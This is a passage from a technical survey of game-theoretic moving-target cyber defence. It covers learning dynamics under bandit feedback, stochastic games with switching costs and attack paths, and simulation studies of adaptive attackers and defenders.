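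Daskalakis and Panageas point out that a matrix with randomly drawn entries has a unique saddle point with probability one. This is less reassuring for moving-target defence, because the entries are structured rather than random. A vulnerability that does the same damage in every configuration can leave the defender with a range of optimal odds, as in the worked example when the damage of $v_2$ is 1.5.

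Convergence can also be very slow. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, traced the delay to saddle points that give some action a small probability. In two games run for 1,500 rounds with a step of 0.2, play approached a saddle point with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 far more slowly than one with equal probabilities. Near the boundary, even a large change in the accumulated payoffs barely changes the probabilities, so the correction from optimism almost vanishes. Their bound on convergence time grows exponentially in $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability at the saddle point, and they prove that this dependence can't be improved.

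A defender with ten configurations, one of which it should use 1% of the time, is in this position. For two-by-two games, however, Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that in at least one of the first $T$ rounds, neither side could gain much by deviating. The gap, which measures how much they could gain, is of order $T^{-1/2}$ in that round, up to logarithmic factors. In some games, though, the probabilities in every one of those rounds are far from the saddle point. The gap matters more to a defender than the probabilities do, but the defender would still have to know which round had the small gap.

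### Learning from one's own losses

Optimistic updates need the vector $Rg_t$, the risk of every configuration against the attacker's current odds. A real defender sees only the damage under the configuration it used. Learning theorists call this *bandit feedback*, after the gambler who learns about a slot machine only by playing it. Results on last-iterate convergence in this setting are recent.

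*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how fast the players' current strategies can be guaranteed to converge when neither player sees the other's actions. It uses the exploitability gap, the same gap between the two sides' guarantees that Robinson used for fictitious play. Over $T$ rounds, no method can guarantee that the gap of the current strategies shrinks faster than $T^{-1/4}$ in root mean square, or $T^{-1/3}$ in mean. Averaged strategies can achieve $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, reducing the gap to 0.1 takes 100 rounds at the $T^{-1/2}$ rate and 10,000 at the $T^{-1/4}$ rate. For a defender who reconfigures once an hour, that is about four days compared with fourteen months.

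Their proof uses a family of two-by-two games that differ by a small number $\varepsilon$. The expected losses of the player choosing rows are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2/3-\varepsilon & 1/3+\varepsilon\\ 1/3 & 2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column player should mix evenly, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The row player's best mix depends on $\varepsilon$, but against an even mixture both rows lose exactly 1/2, so the row player learns nothing about $\varepsilon$. If the row player is the defender, it learns a lot when the attacker plays badly, but less and less as the attacker converges to the equilibrium. The defender needs that information to converge too, so requiring both players to converge slows both down.

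Fiegel and colleagues also gave two methods that match the limit, but neither suits a real contest. The first requires the players to use a shared random number to alternate between exploring and exploiting in the same rounds, which no attacker would agree to do. The second works only if the number of rounds is known in advance.

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed both defects. Their method resembles the rules that Zhu and Başar worked with, except in its penalty. Each player divides its observed loss by the probability of the action it took, as in the 2011 rule, and the learning steps shrink like $t^{-3/4}$, which satisfies both of the 2013 conditions. The penalty is a *log-barrier*, $-\sum_i\ln f_i$, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero and so keeps every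 action in play. Like soft-max, it has a fixed reference and so pulls play towards a slightly shifted point, but its strength fades like $t^{-1/4}$, up to a logarithm, so the shift disappears.

With high probability, the gap then stays below a multiple of $t^{-1/4}$ in every round, again up to a logarithmic factor. The constants are large in theory, but the paper conjectures that they are reasonable in practice. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) reaches the same rate when the players choose from general convex sets instead of lists of actions.

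*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) takes a different route and makes the averages themselves the strategies that the players use. With full information this is simple. If the attacker plays its running average $\bar g_t$, the defender can recover the risks against the underlying strategy, because risk is linear in the odds:

$$Rg_t=t\,R\bar g_t-(t-1)\,R\bar g_{t-1}.$$

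With bandit feedback, the defender doesn't observe $R\bar g_t$ and has to estimate it, so the method loses the $T^{-1/2}$ rate it would otherwise have.

These theorems on last-iterate convergence all assume that both players run the prescribed method. An attacker has no reason to do so, so a defender can't count on the odds settling, whatever rule it chooses. The defender can still secure low regret on its own, which keeps its average damage close to or below the value of the game against any attacker.

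The defender can also use logs that show which exploit the attacker tried, including failed attempts, to estimate the entries of the risk matrix directly and compute its odds from them. Fiegel and colleagues noted in 2025 that their lower bound depends on the players not seeing each other's actions. If both sides could learn this way, and every action kept coming up often enough, the gap would shrink at the faster rate of $T^{-1/2}$.

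## From risk per stage to total risk: stochastic games

Zhu and Başar end their 2013 paper by proposing to replace the separate games at each layer with one stochastic game. An attacker who succeeded at one layer would move on to the game at the next, and the transition probability would be the attacker's chance of success. The defender would minimise the overall risk of the multi-layer system. Pawlick and colleagues describe the proposal in terms of time, with the defender minimising the total risk over the whole game instead of the risk at each stage. The two descriptions are close because the 2013 paper uses "stage" for a layer of the system. If an attacker has to cross the layers in order, adding up the risk over layers also adds it up over time.

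### When total risk changes nothing

Let $r_t$ be the risk in round $t$. The total risk is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. It can express impatience, or the chance that the contest continues for another round. At $\delta=0.9$, damage ten rounds from now counts for about 35% of the same damage today.

If nothing carries over from one round to the next, minimising this sum is the same as minimising the risk of each stage. A defender who plays the saddle-point odds $f^*$ in every round keeps the expected damage per round at or below the value $v$, even if the attacker remembers all earlier rounds. An attacker who plays $g^*$ in every round gets at least $v$ each time. Summed over all rounds with discounting, both guarantees give a total of $v/(1-\delta)$. In the worked example from the 2013 model, where the value is 1.2, the total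 risk at $\delta=0.9$ is 12, and the defender cannot guarantee a lower total by planning ahead.

This is a worst-case result. A defender who knew the attacker's learning rule might do better by looking ahead, because the attacker's estimates carry over between rounds and the defender's moves affect them. But against an attacker whose behaviour is unknown, the proposal makes a difference only if something in the system itself links the rounds.

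### Shapley's equation

Lloyd Shapley introduced the stochastic game in 1953. The game has a finite set of states, and each state $z$ has its own risk matrix $R(z)$. If the defender uses configuration $i$ and the attacker uses attack $j$, the next state is $z'$ with probability $P(z'\mid z,i,j)$. Both players know these probabilities and see the current state.

Let $V(z)$ be the total risk from state $z$ onwards when both sides play optimally. It satisfies

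$$V(z)=\min_f\max_g\sum_{i,j}f_ig_j\Big[R_{ij}(z)+\delta\sum_{z'}P(z'\mid z,i,j)\,V(z')\Big].$$

The expression in square brackets is one entry of a new matrix. It adds the risk of the current round to the discounted risk of all later rounds. Once the future risks are known, each state is therefore an ordinary zero-sum game with its own saddle point.

The future risks in the equation are also its unknowns, but a simple procedure finds them. It starts with any guess for $V$, solves the matrix game in each state, uses the resulting values as the next guess, and repeats. Changing each entry of a matrix by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the value of the game by at most $\varepsilon$, and the guesses enter each matrix multiplied by $\delta$. Each pass therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\delta$, so there is only one solution and the procedure converges to it. The players need only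 *stationary* strategies, in which the odds depend just on the current state.

A defender needs to plan ahead only when its own moves or the attacker's affect which state comes next. Otherwise, the future term is the same in every entry of a state's matrix, and the best odds in each state are those of its stage game. This is true of the "stochastic" games that Zhu, Tembine and Başar studied in 2011. In moving-target defence, moves can affect the next state in two obvious ways. Reconfiguring the system uses resources, and a successful attack may bring the intruder closer to the target.

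### A cost for every move

Suppose each change of configuration in the worked example adds $s$ to the defender's loss. The state is then the current configuration, because it determines whether the defender's next choice adds $s$. We assume that the attacker gains this $s$, which keeps the game zero-sum, and that both sides know the current configuration.

Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2021) analyse games of this type in general in *Repeated Games with Switching Costs*. Their opening example is an inspector who leaves all dump sites unguarded while travelling between them, so the polluter gains from each trip, as the zero-sum assumption requires. For a computer network, they mention server downtime and staff hours as costs, and there the assumption is only a cautious one.

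Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the total risks when the system is currently in $c_1$ and $c_2$. With $\delta=0.9$, the matrix for a system in $c_1$ is

| | Attack on $v_1$ | Attack on $v_2$ | Attack on $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in $c_1$ | $3+0.9V_1$ | $1+0.9V_1$ | $0.9V_1$ |
| Move to $c_2$ | $s+0.9V_2$ | $s+1+0.9V_2$ | $s+2+0.9V_2$ |

The defender still makes the attacks on $v_1$ and $v_3$ equally profitable by using $c_1$ with probability 0.4, because everything new in a row is the same for every attack. The same holds when the system is in $c_2$. Shapley's equation then becomes

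$$V_1=1.2+0.6s+0.9\,(0.4V_1+0.6V_2),\qquad V_2=1.2+0.4s+0.9\,(0.4V_1+0.6V_2).$$

Subtracting gives $V_1-V_2=0.2s$. For $s=1$ the solution is as follows.

| Current configuration | Total risk | Defender's probability of $c_1$ | Attacker's probability of $v_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 16.92 | 0.4 | 0.564 |
| $c_2$ | 16.72 | 0.4 | 0.164 |

A defender who never left $c_2$ would have a total risk of 20, so moving is worth its cost here. (Starting from a guess of zero, Shapley's procedure gets within 0.1 of these values after 50 passes.)

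The cost of moving has changed the attacker's odds but not the defender's, even though the defender bears it, because each side's odds at a saddle point must make the other side indifferent. The cost doesn't affect the attacker's choice between $v_1$ and $v_3$, so the defender's odds stay the same. It does make staying put more attractive to the defender, and the attacker offsets this by aiming more often at the vulnerability that the current configuration exposes, which is $v_1$ in $c_1$ and $v_3$ in $c_2$.

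The defender's odds can't stay the same for every $s$. If the defender chooses $c_1$ with probability $p$, the worst-case damage is the larger of $3p$ and $2(1-p)$, which falls at a rate of 2 until $p=0.4$ and then rises at a rate of 3. The cost of moving and the future risk add a term proportional to $p$, which tilts this V-shaped curve. The lowest point stays at $p=0.4$ until the added slope is steeper than one of the arms. When the system is in $c_2$, the added slope is $s+0.9\times0.2s=1.18s$, which reaches 2 at $s\approx1.69$. Above that value, a defender in $c_2$ should stay there permanently.

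Without discounting, the cut-off is exactly $5/3$, the cost at which stage-equilibrium play became worse than staying in $c_2$ in the earlier discussion of the entropy penalty. What Shapley's equation adds is that no cleverer policy does better on either side of the cut-off. Tsodikovich and colleagues prove this for every game with two actions each: the defender should either play the stage equilibrium in every round or settle in the best fixed configuration. (The third attack in the worked example makes no difference, because $v_2$ is never worth targeting.)

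At $s=2$ and $\delta=0.9$, where moving carries a high penalty, a defender who starts in $c_1$ aims to end up in $c_2$ and stay there. Moving at once gives a total risk of 22, while randomising with the usual odds until the draw is $c_2$, and then staying, gives about 20.6. The immediate move is worse because the attacker would predict it and attack $v_3$.

### When the current configuration should affect the odds

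Two conditions make the defender's best odds depend on the system's current configuration. One is that several odds are equally good in the stage game. If the shared vulnerability $v_2$ does damage of 1.5, any probability of $c_1$ from 0.25 to 0.5 limits the risk to 1.5. The defender can therefore move less often, without increasing the risk from attacks, by choosing $c_1$ with probability 0.5 when in $c_1$ and 0.25 when in $c_2$. The system then moves in a third of rounds, compared with 37.5% under the best fixed odds. Moving is worthwhile up to a cost of 1.5 per move, compared with 1.33 under the best fixed odds.

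The other condition is having more than two configurations. Tsodikovich and colleagues give an example with three hiding places, where an attacker who finds the defender does damage of 1, 2 or 3 depending on the place. Each move costs $c$. Without this cost, the defender uses the places with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which stay optimal up to $c=22/31$, or about 0.71. When $c$ is between 22/31 and about 0.78, a defender in the safest place should never move directly to the most dangerous one, though it may still get there through the middle one. Above about 0.78, a defender that reaches the safest place should stay there.

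In general, the value of the game rises with the reconfiguration cost in finitely many straight-line segments, and one defender strategy stays optimal within each segment. A defender therefore needs only a range for the cost, not a precise figure. The attacker's best odds, however, generally change continuously with the cost.

### The objection of Rass, König and Schauer

In *On the Cost of Game Playing*, Rass, König and Schauer (2017) also start from the objection that payoffs defined on mixed strategies leave out the cost of switching between actions. Their example is a security guard who visits the rooms of a building at random. The optimal visit frequencies don't account for walking distance, but if the guard walks less by checking nearby rooms first, an attacker who sees the guard in one room can guess the next.

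Their remedy avoids stochastic games. The defender uses the same odds $f$ in every round, independently of the last action, and adds the average switching cost to the objective:

$$\min_f\max_g\;\big(f'Rg+f'Sf\big).$$

The entry $S_{ij}$ is the cost of a move between configurations $i$ and $j$. Rass and colleagues also weight the two terms, and use equal weights in their examples. The new term is quadratic because a move involves two independent draws from $f$. In the worked example it equals $2sp(1-p)$, which is $0.48s$ at the stage equilibrium. The method gives the same cut-off of $5/3$ as the undiscounted stochastic game.

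Rass and colleagues test the method on two games with three actions each. In one, the stage equilibrium has a risk of 6.09 and a switching cost of 0.88, for a total of 6.97. Including the cost in the optimisation lowers the total to 6.72. In the other game, they report that including the cost raises the total from 6.98 to 7.39, and they attribute this to the trade-off between the two goals. The trade-off can't explain the increase, because with equal weights the method minimises this total, and the stage equilibrium is one of the strategies it can choose. The quadratic term makes the problem non-convex, as they warn, and 7.39 is only a local minimum. Checking every point where the true minimum could lie shows that it is 6.98, so the stage equilibrium is already the best fixed mixture in that game.

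The quadratic term also creates a problem for a defender who has to learn. Rass and colleagues note that the usual convergence proof for fictitious play no longer applies, because it requires a payoff that is linear in each player's probabilities.

Their worry about predictability is a good reason to reject a predictable route through the rooms with low switching costs, but it doesn't rule out odds that depend on the last action. The optimal stationary strategy in a stochastic game is already computed against an attacker who sees the current configuration and knows the odds of every move from it. Requiring the same odds in every configuration cannot reduce the defender's loss and may increase it. In the game with three hiding places, the increase is tiny. Tsodikovich and colleagues give its maximum as 37/2088, or about 0.018, but their formulas give 1/174, or about 0.006. The increase can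 be much larger when some moves are free and others are not. Finding the best fixed odds is also NP-hard in general.

### Progress along the attack path

In the worked example, switching costs do not change the defender's odds until it stops moving altogether. The attacker's progress has a stronger effect. Suppose that a successful exploit of $v_1$ opens the next layer with probability 0.2, and one of $v_3$ does so with probability 0.8. Exploiting the shared vulnerability $v_2$ never opens it. Switching costs are again zero, and the defender's discounted future loss is 10 higher if the attacker enters the next layer than if it stays outside.

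The effective damage of each attack is its immediate damage plus the expected loss from letting the attacker through:

$$v_1:\;3+0.2\times10=5,\qquad v_2:\;1,\qquad v_3:\;2+0.8\times10=10 .$$

The most harmful vulnerability was $v_1$ in the stage game and is now $v_3$. The defender equalises $5p$ and $10(1-p)$ by using $c_1$ with probability 2/3, which gives an effective risk of 3.33. A defender who kept the stage-optimal probability of 0.4 would face an effective risk of 6, because the attacker would always target $v_3$.

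| Probability of $c_1$ | Highest expected damage in the current round | Highest chance of entry to the next layer | Effective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 48% | 6 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 27% | 3.33 |

The better strategy allows more damage now to lower the chance of a deeper intrusion. In the current round alone, its worst-case risk is 2, the same as never moving from $c_2$. The best fixed configuration was $c_2$ in the stage game but is now $c_1$, which has an effective risk of 5, compared with 10 for $c_2$.

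Looking ahead can also change which vulnerability to repair first. Repairing $v_2$ gains nothing in the stage game. But if $v_2$ opened the next layer with a probability above about 23%, its effective damage would exceed 3.33, and no choice of odds could bring the defender's loss below that damage. A minor flaw that is always present may therefore be the most urgent to fix if it can open the next layer.

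The 10 in this example is an assumption, whereas a full model would calculate it from Shapley's equation. If the attacker crosses the layers in order and never falls back, the defender can start at the innermost layer and work outwards, using each layer's total risk to calculate the effective damages at the layer before it. Zhu and Başar's proposal calls for this calculation, which is hardly bigger than the one they did because it still involves one small game per layer, only with different damages.

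### Models of wireless and cloud networks

*Single Controller Stochastic Games for Optimized Moving Target Defense* (Eldosouky, Saad and Niyato, 2016) applies a stochastic game to a base station that collects data from wireless sensors while an eavesdropper tries every possible encryption key. Long keys would stop the eavesdropper but use too much power, so the base station uses short keys and changes them before the eavesdropper can find them. The state is the encryption technique and key in use. Only the base station's choice determines the next state, so this is a *single-controller* game, like the switching-cost example. The payoffs are not zero-sum.

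Their test system has two techniques with two keys each, and so four states. They list every rule that assigns one action to each state (256 for the defender and 16 for the attacker), then find a Nash equilibrium of the resulting pair of matrices. At a discount factor of 0.75, the defender gains between 5% and about 40% over choosing among the four options with equal probability, depending on the starting state. At discount factors above 0.95, the gain is between 20% and somewhat over 40%.

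These percentages depend on a bonus that the model gives the defender for moving. The bonus is 5 for a new key and 10 for a new technique, as large as the 5 or 10 the defender earns for protecting a packet. In the worked example, by contrast, movement has value only because it makes attacks fail. Eldosouky and colleagues also try a cost that grows with the number of consecutive changes. A cost proportional to this number reduces the defender's payoff significantly, while a logarithmic one barely affects it. Strictly, a cost of this kind makes the number of recent changes part of the state, but their model keeps the original four states.

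*Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense for Strategic Detection of Threats* (Chowdhary, Sengupta and colleagues, 2018) is closer to the 2013 proposal, because the attacker's progress changes the state. ("Markov game" is another name for a stochastic game.) The attacker starts with user access to a directory server in a cloud network and wants full control of a file server, which it can reach directly or through a web server. The defender moves the intrusion detectors. In each state, it chooses which attack to monitor, if any, and monitoring slows the service. The game is zero-sum and has four states, including a final one in which the attacker has won. The damages and the attacks' chances of success come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scale for rating software flaws. For example, an unmonitored attack on the directory server succeeds half the time.

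At a discount factor of 0.8, the optimal strategy is:

| Attacker's position | No monitoring | Monitor the server at the entry | Monitor the web server | Monitor the file server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the entry | 40.4% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Between entry and target | 0% | – | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| One step from the target | 0% | – | – | 100% |

The defender can save resources near the entry but not near the target. Chowdhary and colleagues report that this strategy outperforms both the best fixed placement and uniform random choice, and that its advantage grows as the discount factor approaches one. They also applied the method to a copy of a network from a student security competition. In one part of the network, the defender could run two of five detectors, and the optimal strategy again outperformed uniform choice.

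Neither of these comparisons measures the benefit of planning ahead, because neither uses the stage equilibrium as its baseline. Chowdhary and colleagues give the payoffs for the middle position, so the optimal strategy can be compared with the stage equilibrium there. If the game is played for a single round, the defender's saddle-point strategy is to monitor nothing 5% of the time, the web server 50% and the file server 45%. The optimal long-run probabilities are 0%, 54.7% and 45.3%. In this position, most of the improvement over naive strategies comes from solving a zero-sum game, and planning ahead adds a small correction. Planning ahead has a much larger effect in the worked example above because its two exploits lead to such different positions.

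A companion paper, *Adaptive MTD Security using Markov Game Modeling* (Chowdhary, Sengupta and colleagues, 2018), uses the same components to find the attacker's best policy and place countermeasures that always detect it. This forces the attacker to switch to a policy that requires more resources. Other Markov models let the defender commit to its strategy first.

### What the defender has to know

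The number of states grows quickly when a model includes both kinds of link. If moves are free, the state is the attacker's position. If moves have a cost, it must also include the current configuration of every layer. With four layers, two configurations at each and five possible positions for the attacker, there are 16 combined configurations and 80 states. With ten configurations at each layer, there are 50,000 states. The defender chooses among 10,000 combinations in each state, so with three attacks available, Shapley's equation involves 1.5 billion matrix entries.

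The computation in Eldosouky and colleagues' method grows even faster, because the method lists complete rules instead of solving one state at a time. Four configurations give the defender $4^4=256$ rules, and ten would give ten billion. In Chowdhary and colleagues' model, the number of actions can also grow exponentially, because each way of placing several detectors is a separate action. They limit this growth by dividing the network into small parts and treating each part as a state, but they concede that this division may not always make practical sense.

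Planning further ahead also takes more computation, because the discount factor $\delta$ must be closer to 1. If a defender reconfigures every hour and uses $\delta=0.9$, damage seven hours away counts for less than half as much as immediate damage, which is unsuitable against an intruder who stays for months. Taking a whole month into account requires a factor of about 0.999, and Shapley's procedure then needs roughly a hundred times as many passes. Tsodikovich and colleagues avoid discounting because in computer security many rounds fit into a few hours, and all of them matter equally.

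Transition probabilities are harder to obtain than damages. Suppose that the defender in the attack-path example wrongly believes that $v_1$ and $v_3$ each open the next layer half the time. It would calculate effective damages of 8 and 7 and use $c_1$ with probability 7/15. The true effective risk would be 5.33, only slightly better than the 6 from ignoring the next layer and far from the optimal 3.33. If the defender swapped the two true probabilities, the risk would be 7.33, higher than if it had ignored the next layer. CVSS ratings describe how hard a flaw is to exploit in general and were not designed to give the chance that an intruder gets from one particular server to another. Chowdhary and colleagues list this use of CVSS ratings among the assumptions they want to relax.

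Finally, Shapley's model requires both players to see the state. This is reasonable for the defender's own configuration, but less so for the intruder's position, because intruders hide. Chowdhary and colleagues assume full observability, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the attacker can sit undetected in any part of the network until it tries an exploit.

A small example shows how much the missing information raises the defender's risk. Suppose that exploits of $v_1$ and $v_3$ open the next layer only if the attacker has already stolen a certain password, and that the defender thinks this has happened with probability 1/2. A defender who could see whether the password was stolen would choose the best probabilities for each case, for an average risk of $(1.2+3.33)/2\approx2.27$. A defender who can't see this has to use the same probabilities in both cases. The best choice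 is then to use $c_1$ with probability 2/3, which gives a risk of 2.67. Over many rounds the problem is much harder, because each observed attack changes the defender's belief about the password, and the attacker may forgo a profitable attack to avoid revealing that the password was stolen.

### Learning in a stochastic game

The 2013 model was meant for a defender who doesn't know the damages, and in a stochastic game such a defender doesn't know the transitions either. Learning is also harder because the risk matrix, which is fixed in a repeated game even if the opponent's behaviour changes, now changes as the players learn. Each entry includes the future risk, which depends on how both players will behave in later states, and they are still learning that too. In the attack-path example, a defender who overestimates the danger of the next layer will overuse $c_1$ at the current one, and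 has to correct its odds every time the estimate changes.

Zhu, Tembine and Başar left convergence in such games as an open problem in 2011. *Decentralized Q-learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang, Leslie, Başar and Ozdaglar, 2021) showed that learning can converge in discounted zero-sum games. Each player sees only the state, its own actions and its own payoffs. It estimates the total payoff of every action in every state, chooses actions by a soft-max rule, and updates its estimate of each state's overall value much more slowly than its action estimates.

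The method works because the state values change much more slowly than the players learn. The players therefore face a nearly fixed zero-sum game in each state, and soft-max learning can settle there. The slow update then moves each state value a little towards the value of its game. This amounts to Shapley's procedure in small steps, and it shrinks the error for the same reason as before. *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, 2022) uses the same separation of speeds, but its players see each other's actions. The 2013 rule has no such separation between its estimates and its odds.

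These theorems describe long-run behaviour, but not how many rounds it takes to reach it. They also require the players to keep visiting every state, which is awkward for a defender because the states that matter most, those in which an intruder is close to the target, rarely occur when the defence works. In the attack-path example, the defender can learn from ordinary attacks on the outer layer how much damage $v_1$ and $v_3$ do, but it can learn how much damage a breach of the next layer does only by suffering such breaches.

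## Learning defenders and adaptive attackers in experiments since 2014

Defenders and attackers can play thousands of games in a simulator without real damage. Since 2014, researchers have used simulators to study learning on systems larger than the two-configuration layer that Zhu and Başar simulated. How far their results apply to a real contest depends on whether the attacker kept adapting, whether play settled, and whether anyone tested the method outside a simulator.

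### Evolving attackers against a fixed defender

Two studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory kept the defender's policy fixed and let attackers evolve against it. The first, *Strategic Evolution of Adversaries Against Temporal Platform Diversity Active Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose and Carter, 2014), gave the defender two operating systems and 365 rounds. In each round the attacker put one unit of effort into an exploit for one of the systems, and an exploit took about 100 units to complete. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, improved a population of 30 attack strategies over 100 generations. The attackers evolved more effectively against defenders who switched systems once, halfway through, than against defenders who alternated or chose at random in every round.

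The second study, *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014), used FreeBSD and four versions of Linux. An exploit for one system worked on another with a probability equal to the similarity of their code. The similarity was 0.87 for the two closest Linux systems but less than 0.04 between FreeBSD and any of the Linux systems. Each exploit took about 25 rounds of effort, and the attacker earned nothing until it had broken in for three rounds in a row.

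One defender chose a different system at random each round. The other maximised diversity by cycling through Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD in a fixed order. In games of 75 rounds, the attackers scored lower against the diversity policy. The two policies were roughly equal at 100 rounds, and the random policy was better at 125.

The persistence rule explains the reversal. After about 50 rounds, an attacker can have exploits for Fedora and Debian. These fail against FreeBSD about 93% of the time, and FreeBSD appears in every run of three rounds under the fixed cycle. Under the random policy, about 45% of three-round runs avoid FreeBSD ($0.8\times0.75\times0.75$), so attackers began to profit around round 40. But after about 75 rounds, an attacker can have all three exploits it needs against the fixed cycle, which then offers no protection. The evolved attackers adapted by investing heavily in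 FreeBSD against the cycle and avoiding it against the random policy.

Winterrose and colleagues recommend diversity when the defender can keep an engagement short, which is hard when the intruder decides when to begin and how long to persist. A defender could also combine the two ideas by running FreeBSD every third round and drawing the other systems at random, but the study tested each idea only on its own.

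The attackers' investments settled into a clear pattern within a few generations. However, each run gave the population 3,000 games against an unchanging defender, whereas a real attacker gets far fewer attempts and may face a defender who reacts. The study was done entirely in simulation and left an adaptive defender to future work.

### Double oracle: training against a fixed opponent

Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, trained both the attacker and the defender. Their simulated system has ten servers. In each step, the attacker can probe one server and the defender can wipe and restore one. The $n$th probe of a server since its last restoration succeeds with probability $1-e^{-0.05n}$, which is 5% for the first probe and 39% for the tenth. Restoring a server erases the attacker's progress on it but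 takes it offline for seven steps. The defender sees the probes but not whether they succeeded.

A policy for this game has to specify an action for every possible history of observations, so nobody can list all the policies and solve the resulting matrix. The *double-oracle* algorithm builds a short list instead:

1. Start with a few hand-written policies for each side, and estimate the payoffs of every pairing by simulation.
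2. Find an equilibrium of this small game. It gives each side a mixed strategy over its listed policies.
3. Hold the defender's mixed strategy fixed and train a new attack policy against it. Add this policy to the attacker's list and solve the small game again.
4. Hold the attacker's mixed strategy fixed and train a new defence policy in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until neither side's new policy does better than its current mixed strategy.

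In the two-server game, for example, suppose that both lists contain only server A. The attacker's best response is already to search A, but the defender's is to use B. Once B is on the defender's list, the attacker's best response is to search B, so B joins the attacker's list too. Both lists are now complete, and the small game has the same equilibrium as the full one, with each player choosing A or B with equal probability.

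In this method, the learner always trains against a fixed opponent, so the two sides can't cycle as they can when both adjust their odds at once. Learning only supplies new policies, and the odds come from solving the small game. If the number of policies is finite and every training run finds a true best response, the algorithm must end at an equilibrium of the full game.

Eghtesad and colleagues trained their policies with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run payoff of each action. This finds good responses but not necessarily the best, so the guarantee no longer holds. A better policy may exist even when training fails to find one. In practice, the payoffs stopped improving after about four training runs per side. They were also fairly consistent, with the defender's payoff staying between 87.3 and 90.2 in six runs that used the same settings but started from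 two different sets of policies. With no attacks and no restorations, it would have been 98.2.

The paper also compares the trained policies with simple rules. Against the trained attacker, the trained defender earned 92.4, while a defender that restored servers at random earned 55.3. But a hand-written rule earned 91.3 by restoring any server that had received more than seven probes or none for some time. The gap of 1.1 between the trained defender and this rule is smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so it is weak evidence that deep learning outperforms a sensible rule.

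One training run used 500,000 simulated steps. A defender acting once an hour on a live system would need 57 years to gain as much experience, so the method depends on an accurate simulator. The attacker adapted during training, but the resulting policies are fixed. Eghtesad and colleagues did not test them on a real network.

### Bandit learning from observed damage

Without a simulator, a defender has to learn from its own losses, as in the 2013 model. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* adapts algorithms for bandit feedback to this task. Its first method, FPL-MTD, needs no information about vulnerabilities or attackers. In each round, it picks a configuration at random with a probability of 0.7%. Otherwise, it subtracts random noise and the switching cost from each configuration's estimated reward and deploys the configuration with the highest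 result.

Like the 2011 rule of Zhu and colleagues, the method divides by the probability of the choice it made. That probability has no convenient formula here, so the method simulates its own choice repeatedly until the same configuration comes up. If the probability is $p$, this takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so multiplying by the number of attempts can replace the division.

The second method, FPL-MaxMin, requires a list of vulnerabilities, the frequency of each type of attacker, and logs of who attacked and with which exploit. It estimates the damage from each vulnerability rather than each configuration, so an attack on one configuration also informs its estimates for others with the same vulnerability. It then rates each configuration by its worst vulnerability for each type of attacker.

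The first test used the web application of Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues, which has only four configurations. No method was clearly best. A strategy computed with full knowledge of both sides' payoffs did poorly because it switched about 500 times in 1,000 rounds.

For a harder test, the researchers generated 20 systems with 10 to 20 configurations and 500 to 800 vulnerabilities each, and drew the severities from the distribution in the National Vulnerability Database. Both new methods performed about as well on these systems as the full-knowledge strategy. Against an attacker who always chose the best response to the defender's record so far, FPL-MTD's improvement over choosing configurations uniformly at random was 72%, 116% and 412% greater than the improvements achieved by three other learning methods.

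The paper also explains why no learning method can guarantee low *policy regret* here. Policy regret compares the defender's result with what a single fixed configuration would have achieved, allowing for the different moves the attacker would then have made. Suppose one attacker never attacks if the first configuration is $c_1$ and otherwise attacks in every round, while another does the opposite. The defender can't tell which attacker it faces until it has chosen its first configuration, so its policy regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever algorithm it uses. Ordinary regret, which takes the attacker's actual moves as given, can still be low if switching is free.

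The best-response attacker kept adapting during these tests, but the researchers measured total rewards over 1,000 rounds, not whether the defender's odds settled. The vulnerability scores came from real software, while all the attacks were simulated.

### Planning with an estimate of who is attacking

A bandit algorithm chooses for the current round only. *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense with Dynamic Threat Modeling* (Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar, 2024) adds planning by using a Markov decision process whose state is the current configuration and whose action is the choice of the next one. The process is *factored* because it describes a configuration by its parts, such as a programming language and a database, which allows separate, smaller reward terms for different parts of the system.

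The defender also estimates which type of attacker it faces. It counts the successful attacks by each type and corrects for how often that type succeeds, because skilled attackers are over-represented among the successes. Each success loses half its weight every round, so one from ten rounds ago counts for about a thousandth of a new one. The defender then solves the decision process again with the new estimates. It needs to know how often each known type succeeds and how much damage it does, but not what the attackers want.

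In the main experiment, a web application could run in PHP or Python with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. An unknown type of attacker made 15% of the attacks, except between rounds 330 and 660, when it made 90%. On average, the new method earned 13% more than FPL-MTD, 34% more than a simple learning rule that usually picks the action with the best estimate, and 56% more than random switching. When the attackers instead chose the most harmful attack against the policy they had observed, these advantages were 15%, 20% and 52%.

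These percentages depend on an arbitrary constant. The defender receives 200 points per round before any losses, so halving the average loss from 40 to 20 would raise the defender's average score by only 12.5%, from 160 to 180.

The more serious problem is that one configuration is the safest throughout. The paper's damages, success rates and attacker frequencies give the following expected damage per round:

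| Configuration | Usual mix of attackers | Unknown attacker dominant |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, MySQL | 32.0 | 72.2 |
| Python, MySQL | 27.9 | 64.4 |
| PHP, PostgreSQL | 36.3 | 80.7 |
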